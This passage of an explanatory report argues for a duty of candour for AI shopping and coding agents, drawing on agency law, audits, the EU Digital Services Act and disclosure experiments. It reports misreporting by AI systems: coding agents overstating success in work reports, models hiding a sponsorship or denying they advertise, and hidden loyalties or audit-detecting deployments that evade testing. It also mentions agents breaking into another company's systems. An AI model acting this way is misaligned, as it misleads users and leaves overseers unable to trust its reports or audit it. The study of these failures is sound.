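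Sometimes the necessary record doesn't exist. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that agents often use their users' own login details, so a shop's records show the user as the buyer but not the company behind the agent. They want agents to carry verifiable identities, which proposals to register agents would support.

### Who gets access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access covers the whole model. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, including source code, logs and internal documents. This is especially useful for checking loyalty, because a commission deal is in a contract and may leave no trace in the model. Outsiders often get only black-box access,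 and developers decide who gets more.

How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, their number of queries and how much of the audited model they could see. In one task, the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average, and more queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access to the model. Steering is also a difference between averages, so an honest company could probably give an auditor a generous number of queries instead of the model itself. This is an inference, because the models audited in that task were small classifiers, not shopping agents.

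The result was different in another task, where the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting this. A similar problem would arise if a company recognised an auditor's requests and sent them to an agent more neutral than the one its users get. Even thousands of extra queries might then produce only reassuring answers. More generally, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns that a loyalty deliberately hidden in a model may escape outside testing.

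Even after a serious incident, outsiders may get limited access. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

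Companies can audit themselves more easily than outsiders can. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found that nearly 75 percent took an internal approach, largely because outsiders lacked access. An internal team can see contracts and logs, but it works for the company with the conflict of interest. It may also be unable to inspect a ranking system or tool that belongs to another company. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss, and concludes that nobody has a complete view.

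On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits and share data with regulators and approved researchers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these obligations begin in January 2027 and include a public archive of advertisements.

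The data could include several of the records in the table. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers may request, including data used to personalise recommendations, advertising prices, the results of experiments on new features, and the prices of goods sold through a service. A company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, but it can ask for stricter confidentiality.

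Researchers must show that they need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures against them, so they would have to present steering as such a risk. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. But *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered such research. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unsettled how far the duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web.

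## What would an AI system have to tell its user?

The duty of candour would require the company behind a shopping agent to tell users if a seller pays it, and to disclose other facts that bear on the service, even if nobody asks. The company could disclose the payment in one sentence, while an auditor might need months of testing and many confidential records to discover it. But a notice covering everything that influences an answer would be too long to read, so the duty needs a test for which facts the company must disclose.

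### What a human agent or doctor must disclose

American agency law requires agents to inform their principals. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, as Kolt quotes it, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the agent knows the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. Kolt adds that agents must disclose their own breaches and must prove they disclosed enough. A shorter California provision, *Ca. Civ. Code § 2020*, requires an agent to use ordinary diligence to keep the principal informed of what the agent does.

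DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* treats this as a duty of performance that helps the principal stay in control. A principal who doesn't know what the agent is doing can't correct or dismiss the agent. It gives the example of Yahoo's chief executive, who may have breached the duty by withholding from the board material information about changes to her deputy's pay.

The leading American case on doctors' financial interests is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). John Moore had leukaemia, and in October 1976 his doctor, David Golde, advised him to have his spleen removed. According to Moore, Golde had arranged before the operation to use parts of the spleen for research and did not tell him. Over the next seven years, Moore travelled from Seattle to Los Angeles for visits at which Golde took more samples. The university patented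 a cell line grown from Moore's cells, and a biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

The court was deciding only whether Moore could sue, so it assumed his account was true. It held that a doctor who asks a patient to consent to a procedure must disclose any personal interest unrelated to the patient's health that may affect the doctor's judgment. Golde argued that research on cells already removed could not harm the patient. The court replied that a doctor with existing research plans might take them into account, even unconsciously, when recommending the operation. Moore did not have to show that the operation was unnecessary.

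The court also considered when Golde's interests arose. Moore had no claim over his first blood tests, on 5 October, because he did not allege that Golde had any plans for his cells by then. By the operation on 20 October, he had such plans. Golde's statement that the research was purely academic had become false by May 1979, when he began work on a patent. By the same reasoning, an AI company that signs a deal in March cannot rely on a truthful statement from January that it had no partners.

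The court held that the university and the companies had no duty of their own to disclose anything to Moore, because they were not his doctors. It left open whether they could be liable for what Golde did. An AI developer that never deals with users directly could likewise argue that it has no duty to disclose anything to them, even when it is the only company that has the information.

### Which facts are material

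The court asked what a reasonable patient would want to know before deciding. The equivalent test for an AI system is what a reasonable user would want to know before relying on it. That can include facts that wouldn't change the user's decision. If both sellers charge $425 and one pays the company a commission, most users would want to know about the commission, even if they then bought from that seller.

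Section 8.11 also covers facts that the agent knows this particular principal would want to know. Most shoppers don't care which company owns a seller, but that fact is material to a user who has told the agent that they are boycotting the parent company.

Many influences fail the test, such as an instruction to use a friendly tone. Others matter but need only one notice. If every seller pays the company the same fee, the fee gives the company no reason to prefer one seller, but it does give the company a reason to encourage users to buy rather than wait. Users should learn about the fee before they start using the agent. DeMott describes a similar case, *Martin v. Heinold Commodities*, in which an Illinois court required a broker to explain its fees to prospective clients. The fees were complicated, and clients could not find the information elsewhere.

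The company has to volunteer any material fact. A duty only to answer truthfully when asked would be weaker, as Moore's allegations show. He alleged that Golde said nothing about his plans before the operation, and that when Moore later asked whether his cells had commercial value, he was told they had none. A duty to answer truthfully would have covered the second complaint but not the first, because Moore had no reason to ask in 1976. Users who can't see the system prompt also have no reason to ask. In the sponsorship tests by Wu and colleagues, models that mentioned a sponsored flight usually left out the sponsorship, although nobody had told them to hide it.

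It is harder to say who has to know the fact. Kolt points out that what an AI agent "knows" or "should know" is an open scientific question. Placing the duty on a company avoids some of this difficulty, since its contracts and logs show what it knew. But the fact still has to reach the user, and the model that writes the answer often doesn't have it.

| Fact | Who usually has the information | When the user needs it |
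|---|---|---|
| Payments and ownership ties | The deployer, and the model only if someone tells it | Before choosing or paying |
| Instructions that narrow the help | The deployer, and the model that receives them | When they first limit an answer |
| Options left out of the search | Whoever runs the search, often not the model | With the recommendation |
| A switch to another or weaker model | Whoever directs the request to a model | Before relying on the answer |
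| Use, storage or reporting of the conversation | The deployer and the developer | Before typing anything private |
| Mistakes, doubts and unfinished work | The model, if its records show them | In its report on the work |

### Payments and ownership ties

Suppose the shopping agent's company puts this sentence in its terms of service:

> We may receive compensation from selected partners, which helps us improve your experience.

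The sentence is true, but it is a bad disclosure. It would be just as true of a company that takes a commission on every sale as of one that took a single commission last year, and it does not mention the $425 offer. A good disclosure would appear on the payment screen:

> Seller A charges $450 and pays us $40 if you buy. Seller B charges $425 for the same item and pays us nothing. Which seller would you like?

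The user now knows the size of the payment and the alternative, and has a real choice before any money is paid. California has a similar rule for doctors, which the court cited in Moore's case. A doctor who refers a patient to an organisation in which the doctor has a significant financial interest must disclose that interest in writing, and must tell the patient that they may go elsewhere.

The company also needs the user's consent if it wants to keep the $40. Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), consent must concern either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A user who picks Seller A on that screen has agreed to a specific payment, while a clause about "selected partners" specifies very little. The company couldn't establish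 consent by arguing that all shopping agents take commissions. DeMott notes that a principal who doesn't know about an industry's custom of self-dealing does not consent to it by hiring someone from that industry.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* suggests that an agent could state a conflict arising from ownership ties at the top of its message. A coding agent that is about to build its own developer's model into a customer's software should do this before the customer starts paying for each use.

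Sometimes the deployer first has to find out that there is a payment, because most of the advertisements Pouryousef and colleagues found in outside tools were unlabeled.

### Narrow instructions and missing options

An instruction can limit the help a user gets without favouring anyone. The newsletter article *Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?*, one customer's complaint, reports that two lines added to the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 16 April 2026 limited the text between tool uses to 25 words and final responses to 100 words. A hundred words can describe a small repair but not a change to dozens of files, and a user who reads a short report may assume it is complete.

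The company could solve this without publishing its prompt, by telling users that reports are short and that they can ask for details. Users can lose more when an instruction rules out a whole kind of help. If a lender tells its assistant never to mention emergency grants, a user with rent due should at least learn that the assistant discusses only loans.

Missing options are similar, except that the model may not be able to report them. An agent that Amazon has blocked from its store, like Meta's Muse, could claim to have found the lowest price when it had found only the lowest price on the sites it could reach. The good disclosure above would need another sentence, such as "We searched 12 shops but could not search Amazon."

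If the platform left out sellers because they paid too little, the notice should give that reason too. A user can check a shop that is missing for technical reasons, but if sellers were left out over payment, the user has reason to distrust the whole list. The search software has to supply the information about which sellers were left out and why.

### A silent switch to another model

In June 2026, users discovered that Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, and that the backlash prompted the company to become more transparent. Because Anthropic had not told the affected users directly, a researcher who received a poor answer could easily have blamed the question or given up on a good idea.

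A notice works better if it comes with the answer. The blog rentierdigital.xyz describes a notice that appears mid-task when Fable 5 hands coding work to another Claude model, Opus 4.8. The blog also reports a test by a benchmark project, BridgeMind, in which Fable 5 handed 9 of 12 debugging tasks to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind scored those nine as zero, so the drop in Fable 5's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9 probably reflects how often the switch happened, not the quality of the work. Someone deciding whether to pay for Fable 5 would want to know how often it happens.

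Switching models can save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a company that hosts models for others could charge for a large model while running a smaller or compressed one, or reroute requests when the model being paid for is busy. The company could also recognise test questions and send only those to the model being paid for. The deployer that rents the model may then be deceived along with its users.

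*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to check whether a service is substituting another model for the one it advertises. The tester sends the service 200 requests and counts the replies that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. In tests on real services where one request in ten went to a substitute, the method detected the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. The requests cost less than 16 cents, and the test also takes a few minutes of computing. Section 8.11 covers facts that an agent should know, and a deployer could hardly claim that it had no way to find out about a swap when the test costs so little. However, the tester needs a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders cannot use the method on models that developers keep private.

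A service can also get worse while the model's name stays the same. In April 2026, Claude users were swapping anecdotes and benchmark results to work out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). One possible cause was how long the model thought before answering. Anthropic says it sets a default effort level for Claude Code, and that in its tests medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay. Users can select another level, but they are unlikely to if they don't know that the default trades off intelligence against speed. Another possible cause was a bug, introduced on 26 March according to the newsletter, that kept erasing Claude's record of its earlier reasoning.

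If section 8.11 applied to Anthropic, the company would have to tell users about a lower default when it set one. It would have to tell them about the bug only once it found the bug or should have found it.

Lange extends the duty of candour to material changes in an assistant's persona, its memory and when it intervenes in a conversation. He finds that terms of service and similar documents partly meet this duty at the start of a relationship with a user, but that companies do less to keep existing users informed.

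### What happens to the conversation

People decide what to reveal based on who they think will see it. Before pasting her landlord's offer into an assistant, the café owner would have wanted to know whether the company would keep it or train models on it, because a later notice would come too late for her to withhold it.

The AI Downside's *'I'll Simply Cancel'* (2026) collected complaints from the forum Hacker News in September 2026. Some users objected that Google's Gemini app would not run unless they agreed to let Google train on their data. They knew this before they had to decide, so they were objecting to the lack of choice rather than a lack of candour. Others praised Cursor, a coding tool, for repeatedly asking about its privacy setting instead of silently switching it on. These remarks come from a few forum users and do not show what most people want.

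If a company reports a conversation to the police, warning the user at the time could defeat the purpose. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* would allow an agent to pass on private information without permission only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a criminal investigation. The company could still explain in advance what it reports and to whom. Users would then know the rule when deciding what to type, even if they never heard about a particular report.

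### Mistakes, doubts and unfinished work

Users often see little of an AI agent's work except its final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In the same study, agents admitted that 339 claims were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and 69 percent of those claims overstated the agent's success.

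In one session, a user reported that a database was missing some tables. The agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user complained, and found that the code discarded every instruction it was meant to run. The agent had changed the code, but nothing in its records showed that the change worked. To be candid, it would have had to tell the user that the fix was in place but untested. Problems of this kind took an average of 4.3 further user turns and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time to resolve.

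Yang and colleagues counted unsupported claims along with false ones, so these figures don't show that the agents meant to deceive anyone. For candour, though, the intention matters less than the effect, because a user who believes a task is finished will stop checking it.

According to DeMott, an agent who stops working without notifying the principal breaches the duty of loyalty under agency law. If a shop's website blocks the shopping agent halfway through its search, the agent should tell the user at once, because they might otherwise miss a sale they thought it was watching.

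An AI system's doubts are worth reporting when they concern something specific that the user is about to act on. If the system says that Seller B's returns policy is unclear, the user can check the policy. A reminder that AI can make mistakes is the same for every purchase, so the user can't learn from it what to check.

### What a company may keep back

DeMott notes that section 8.11 does not require an agent to breach a superior duty to someone else. Suppose two users of the same company's agents are bidding for the same used camera, and the first has set a limit of $600. The company must keep that limit from the second user, even though knowing it would be useful to them. If the company's agents act for both the buyer and the seller, section 8.06 requires the company to tell each of them that it also acts for the other.

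A deployer has a weaker case for keeping its own trade secrets from users, because they protect its own interest rather than someone to whom it owes a duty. It can reasonably keep its ranking formula and the exact wording of its system prompt confidential, as long as users learn about any material effects. Hiding a commission is harder to justify. If Seller A insists on a confidentiality clause, the deployer can refuse the commission. Signing the clause should not excuse it from telling users, because any fiduciary could then escape the duty by promising secrecy to whoever paid them.

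Safety can justify keeping some details secret. If Anthropic published exactly which requests Fable 5 passes to another model, people could rephrase their requests to avoid the switch. But users can learn that another model wrote their answer without learning what triggered the switch. A determined attacker could still try many phrasings to see which ones bring up the notice, but ordinary refusals reveal the same information, and developers accept that risk.

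The remaining problem is the number of notices. In Moore's case, the court conceded that disclosing a doctor's interests might distract patients from their health, but it held that patients must decide for themselves what is in their interests. A patient makes few such decisions, but someone who sends an assistant 30 requests a day would see 90 notices if each response included three. Companies can reduce that number by explaining permanent arrangements once and giving later notices only for the decisions those arrangements affect.

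Users can also ask to be told less. The duty does not cover types of information the principal does not want, so a user could switch off notices about commissions under a dollar. The company should not switch them off by default.

### Declining to answer and denying

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent whether it has instructions to favour any seller. It has such instructions, but its deployer has told it to keep them confidential. If it replies that it has instructions it can't discuss, the user doesn't get the answer but has a reason to check the price elsewhere. The user loses that reason and believes something false if the agent says it has none.

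How much a refusal reveals depends on what other agents do. Suppose 30 percent of shopping agents have such an instruction. If those agents decline to answer and the rest truthfully say no, every refusal reveals a sponsor. If all agents decline, the user should still put the chance that an agent has a sponsor at 30 percent. If all agents say no, the chance is still 30 percent, but a user who trusts the answer will put it at zero. False denials also harm honest companies, because users can no longer rely on a true "no".

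A developer could therefore let deployers keep the wording of their prompts secret while training its models never to deny that confidential instructions exist. The company would still have to make any disclosure it owes the user. If Seller A pays $40 for the preference, the company should say so on the payment screen, whether or not the user asks about instructions.

### Training models to report their own faults

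Ordinary training can discourage AI systems from being candid. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 points when its program passes a set of tests, and it passes by cheating. If one score covers both the work and the agent's report on it, the agent could lose all 10 points by admitting that it cheated, so training would favour saying nothing.

In late 2025, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026), researchers at OpenAI trained models to write a "confession" after the main answer and rewarded its honesty separately from how well the model did the task. In the example, the agent would keep its 10 points and earn more for admitting that it had cheated. The confessions missed little of the misbehaviour. Training still rewards the cheating, however, so a model might cheat and then report it.

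Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler method on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. They trained it on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answered a school-level question and then, when asked, truthfully said whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong. The exchanges contained no hidden aims or secret instructions.

The researchers then gave the model four long tasks. In one, it had to book flights for visitors to a conference, while its system prompt told it to use only American Airlines, even though those flights were far more expensive, and to keep this confidential. They ran each task 20 times with the hidden aim and 20 times without it, and questioned the model after each run. They scored the answers with an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the model admits every hidden aim and never reports one it doesn't have.

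Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden aim and scored 0. Afterwards it scored 0.98, and it falsely confessed in at most 1 percent of cases. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details of the hidden aim, depending on the task. When they also gave the model an innocent cover story to tell, the results did not change on three of the four tasks.

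This is strong evidence that training can make a model admit its hidden aims instead of denying them, but the model still fell short of candour. It confessed only when questioned. The questioning worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question, and more open questions, which an ordinary user would ask, led to more denials and refusals. The model also pursued its hidden aims about as often as before, so the visitors would still have ended up with expensive flights. And a deployer with a secret sponsor would avoid a model that revealed the secret, unless every developer trained its models this way.

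Both methods of training for honesty could also make a model worse at its work, because they adjust the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that produce its ordinary answers. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to get questions wrong so that it would have something to admit. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest persona in a separate add-on that stays off while the model does its main task, so training the add-on cannot change how the model does that task.

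Separate software could also check the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the records of the work and looks for the common faults they had identified. On 419 reports, its F1 score, averaged across faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93 percent, about 13 points higher than when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. A deployer could run such a check before the user sees the report and have the agent correct any faults.

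## Does disclosure protect users?

Users who are told about a conflict of interest still have to work out how it affects the advice they get. If the shopping agent's company discloses that it takes commissions, users know to distrust the $450 recommendation, but not whether it is wrong or by how much. Economists using mathematical models and psychologists running experiments on paid volunteers have both found conditions under which disclosure leaves people worse off.

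### Why a known bias still costs information

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who has information a listener needs, but who wants the listener to act on it somewhat differently from how the listener would prefer. The listener knows exactly how their interests differ, so the conflict of interest is fully disclosed. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the adviser faces no direct penalty for what they say, and nobody can check or enforce it. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

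Lecture notes from Columbia University give a simple example of this. Suppose a user asks an adviser how much to spend on a computer. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only the adviser knows it. The user knows that the adviser wants them to spend $50 more than the right amount. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount it wants, so missing by $200 is four times as bad as missing by $100.

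The user might try subtracting $50 from whatever the adviser recommends. But an adviser who expected this would add another $50, the user would subtract that too, and soon no exact figure would be believable. Vague messages can still work. The adviser can say that the right amount is low, medium or high, provided that an adviser whose information falls exactly on the border between two ranges has no reason to prefer either message. This condition makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias. If N is the number of ranges, w the width of the lowest and b the bias, all as fractions of the full $1,000, the ranges fill the scale when

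N × w + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The lowest range must have some width, so the number of ranges, N, must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three. The cut-offs are then near 0.13 and 0.47.

| Right amount | Message | What the user spends |
|---|---|---|
| Below $133 | Low | $67 |
| $133 to $467 | Medium | $300 |
| Above $467 | High | $733 |

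The user's typical error (the root mean square) is about $126. That is less than the $289 error from ignoring the adviser and always spending $500, but more than twice the $50 bias that caused it. With a bias of $250 (b = 0.25), the adviser cannot credibly send even two distinct messages, so the advice conveys nothing.

The adviser doesn't gain from this either, because the user allows for the bias and so spends the right amount on average. Both would do better if the adviser could make a binding promise to report the exact figure. An enforceable duty of loyalty could create such a promise, but disclosure does not.

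Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared this situation with one in which the listener does not know the adviser's bias. In many scenarios, both sides did better without disclosure. For example, suppose half of all advisers want users to spend $250 too much and the other half want them to spend $250 too little. If a user knows which kind of adviser they have, they learn nothing from the advice and spend $500. If they don't know, "spend more" still carries some information, because the first kind of adviser says it whenever the right amount is above $250 and the second only when it is above $750. The user can then spend about $688 after "spend more" and $313 after "spend less", which reduces the typical error from $289 to about $220.

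*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) adds the possibility that the adviser knows nothing. Suppose a user asks what a used car is worth and the adviser stays silent. If the user knows that the adviser profits from high valuations, they will take the silence as bad news and offer too little, even if the adviser had no information. The paper finds that mandatory disclosure hurts the user when the adviser's bias is small.

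These models are a weak argument for letting AI companies keep their deals secret. Secrecy can help users when advisers may be biased in opposite directions, but most shopping agents that take commissions would gain from more spending. The examples also give the user only one adviser, while a real user who learns of a conflict can go elsewhere, which may help more than any correction to the advice.

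### Advisers who disclosed and exaggerated

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The 147 participants, all students, acted as advisers or clients and estimated the value of six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30. Advisers knew this range and examined each jar closely. Clients received a written suggestion from an adviser, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

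Clients estimated the value of jars worth $18.16 on average and earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate. Some advisers earned more when the client was accurate, while others earned more the further the client's estimate exceeded the true value. In one version, clients saw a note about this second incentive in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average per jar | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser rewarded for high estimates, disclosed |
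|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers also privately recorded what they thought each jar was worth. Their suggestions were $3.32 above these estimates without disclosure and $7.10 above with it. Clients became more sceptical with disclosure, and the gap between the suggestion and the client's estimate grew by about $2.50, but the suggestions had risen by $4.

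The results for advisers are firmer than those for clients. The increase in clients' errors was statistically significant, but the fall in their earnings just missed the usual threshold, and the growth in their scepticism could be due to chance. The task was also flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars. An inflated suggestion was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one, and a client who discounted it could end up further away.

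Cain and his co-authors therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each client kept the same adviser for all four, and advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while those rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,000 either way. This time clients discounted the conflicted advice significantly, which tended to improve their estimates, but advisers with a conflict exaggerated by about $19,000 more when they disclosed it.

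Cain offers two explanations for the exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined both explanations.

Clients discount biased advice too little partly because a number influences them even when they distrust it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and gave them suggested answers that were 50 percent too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the person suggesting the answer was trying to make them answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

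### The pressure to go along

Disclosure can also make people follow advice that they trust less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, had advisers recommend one of two lotteries, A or B, to a stranger. Each was a roll of a die for small prizes. Of 49 people in a pilot test, 98 percent preferred A, and on average they would have paid about $30 for its prizes and $11 for B's. An adviser with a conflict could win a prize only if the stranger chose B. Some of these advisers had to write this on the form they handed over, and the others had to keep quiet about it. The researchers varied the setting over six experiments, four of which compared disclosure with silence:

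| Setting | Chose B without disclosure | Chose B after the adviser disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Small prizes, adviser watching | 42% | 76% |
| Larger prizes, adviser watching | 30% | 75% |
| Only the adviser knew one prize in each lottery | 55% | 82% |
| Adviser left before the choice | 12% | 42% |

In most of these experiments, choosers could see every prize in both lotteries, so a lack of information does not explain the results. In the first experiment, among choosers whose adviser recommended B, average trust in the adviser fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale after disclosure, but discomfort about turning the adviser down rose from 2.57 to 3.14. Sah and colleagues think choosers heard "I gain if you choose B" as a request for a favour, and compare the effect to the pressure people feel when a beggar approaches them.

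When the researchers disclosed the conflict in a written note, 53 percent of people chose B, compared with 75 percent when the adviser disclosed it. In another experiment, 43 percent chose B when the adviser did not know about the note, 60 percent when the adviser knew, and 77 percent when the adviser made the disclosure. A note removed much of the pressure, but it doesn't seem to have protected people. In the first experiment, 42 percent had chosen B with no disclosure, although the prizes were slightly different.

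Letting choosers reconsider after the adviser had left also helped. Among those who had heard a disclosure and first decided in front of the adviser, the share picking B fell from 71 percent to 41 percent.

This pressure is probably weaker with a shopping agent, because choosing another seller on a screen doesn't mean disappointing someone face to face. It could return if a companion chatbot presents itself as a friend and mentions that it depends on the user's subscription.

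The advisers' behaviour may carry over to AI in a different form. Software presumably feels no guilt that disclosure could relieve, but the staff who set its aims might allow more aggressive selling once users have been told about the conflict of interest. Exaggeration could also arise without any psychological cause. If a "Sponsored" label cuts sales and the company keeps whichever wording sells best, the system will drift towards stronger sales talk that offsets the label's effect.

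### Evidence that disclosure can work

Clients in the coin experiment had to rely on the adviser, and advisers faced no penalty for misleading them. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, changed both conditions. An investor decided how much, if anything, to invest in a risky asset and estimated an unknown value. If the estimate was close, the investment doubled. Otherwise, the investor lost half of it. The adviser earned more when the investor's estimate was higher, but only if the investor put money in.

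Under these conditions, disclosure did not make advisers more biased, but it didn't reduce their bias enough by itself. In some versions, the investor could also pay to punish an adviser for bad advice. The investor got no money back, yet advisers were much less biased and investors' estimates were more accurate when both disclosure and punishment were available. Church and Kuang had expected punishment to do little without disclosure, because investors who suspect nothing have no reason to pay for it. Their results suggest that disclosure is more useful when it helps people walk away or hold someone responsible.

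Disclosure can also change which deals a company makes. Sah and Loewenstein (2013), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. The coin experiment could not show this because the researchers assigned the conflicts. An AI company can choose whether to accept a seller's commission. Suppose a seller offers $40 per sale, and three in four users pick a competitor after seeing a clear notice. The deal then earns the company an average of $10 per purchase instead of $40, so the company may turn it down. That would benefit even users who never read notices.

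Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are less optimistic. They acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is often unintentional. A doctor may sincerely prefer a drug whose maker pays for her research, and a patient who looks for signs of dishonesty will find none. A user would have the same difficulty with an AI model that picked up a preference in training and gives plausible reasons for each recommendation.

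Evidence from outside the laboratory gives little sign that disclosure has a large benefit. Sah and colleagues cite research suggesting that laws requiring doctors to disclose payments are unlikely to have much effect on what they prescribe. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports that patients who believe doctors accept gifts from drug companies trust doctors less. Lower trust helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. Robertson notes in *Biased Advice* that the relative merits of disclosure, bans and other remedies are poorly understood.

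### Labels on advertisements in chatbot replies

A label can't help people who overlook it. Tang, Sun and colleagues tested this with 179 people in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), published the following year as *Ads that Talk Back*. Participants did four short tasks with a chatbot and then used it freely for a few minutes. The researchers told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some participants got ordinary answers, while others got answers with advertisements worked in, with or without a label. Half of each group used GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5. The label was a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply that contained an advertisement. Clicking it opened an explanation of why the user was seeing that advertisement.

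About half of the people in the labelled groups did not notice the link, even though the chatbot advertised products nearly eight times per conversation on average. At most four people clicked on it. In the groups that saw advertisements, 67 to 88 percent of people noticed products or brands, but many did not recognise them as advertising. Some mistook the product links for references, which made the answers look better researched.

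This may help explain why participants rated GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than GPT-4o without any. Labelling the advertisements lowered the ratings on every quality the researchers measured, though the labelled version still scored higher than the advertisement-free one on credibility and helpfulness. A company that judged its product by ratings would therefore have a reason to include advertisements and leave out the labels. However, participants who learned of the advertising often called it manipulative or intrusive.

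About 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the ads, far more than clicked on the link. Most wanted it to remove them. GPT-4o generally did, but GPT-3.5 struggled to. One participant reported asking the chatbot whether it was paid to advertise and being told that it wasn't. Tang and colleagues recommend letting users control ads through the conversation, which would work only if the model answered such questions truthfully.

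In another case, a participant asked for help with a job application, and the chatbot added a sentence to the cover letter about the applicant using Canva, a design program. A label under the reply would not protect an employer who read the letter, and the applicant could easily send the letter without noticing the sentence.

The study tested one label design on groups of about 30 people, using models that are now old. Its chatbot advertised whenever it could, so less frequent advertisements might be even harder to spot. ChatGPT's advertisements should be easier to recognise because they appear separately below the answer.

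*LLMAdBench*, from September 2026, compares advertisement positions within a reply. In each of 258 conversations, its researchers placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a label. Participants compared the versions in pairs. The researchers turned these choices into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so each position would score 0.25 if participants had no preference.

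People preferred an unlabelled advertisement late in the answer (0.352) to one after the answer (0.281). When the advertisement was labelled, they preferred it after the answer (0.364, compared with 0.252 for late in the answer). An unlabelled advertisement reads more smoothly when it blends in, but a visible label makes it an interruption. Labelling also brought users' and advertisers' interests closer together. Without a label, the position people liked best scored low for likely clicks. With one, placing the advertisement after the answer scored highest for both preference and likely clicks. A company that has to label its advertisements therefore has less reason to hide them inside the advice.

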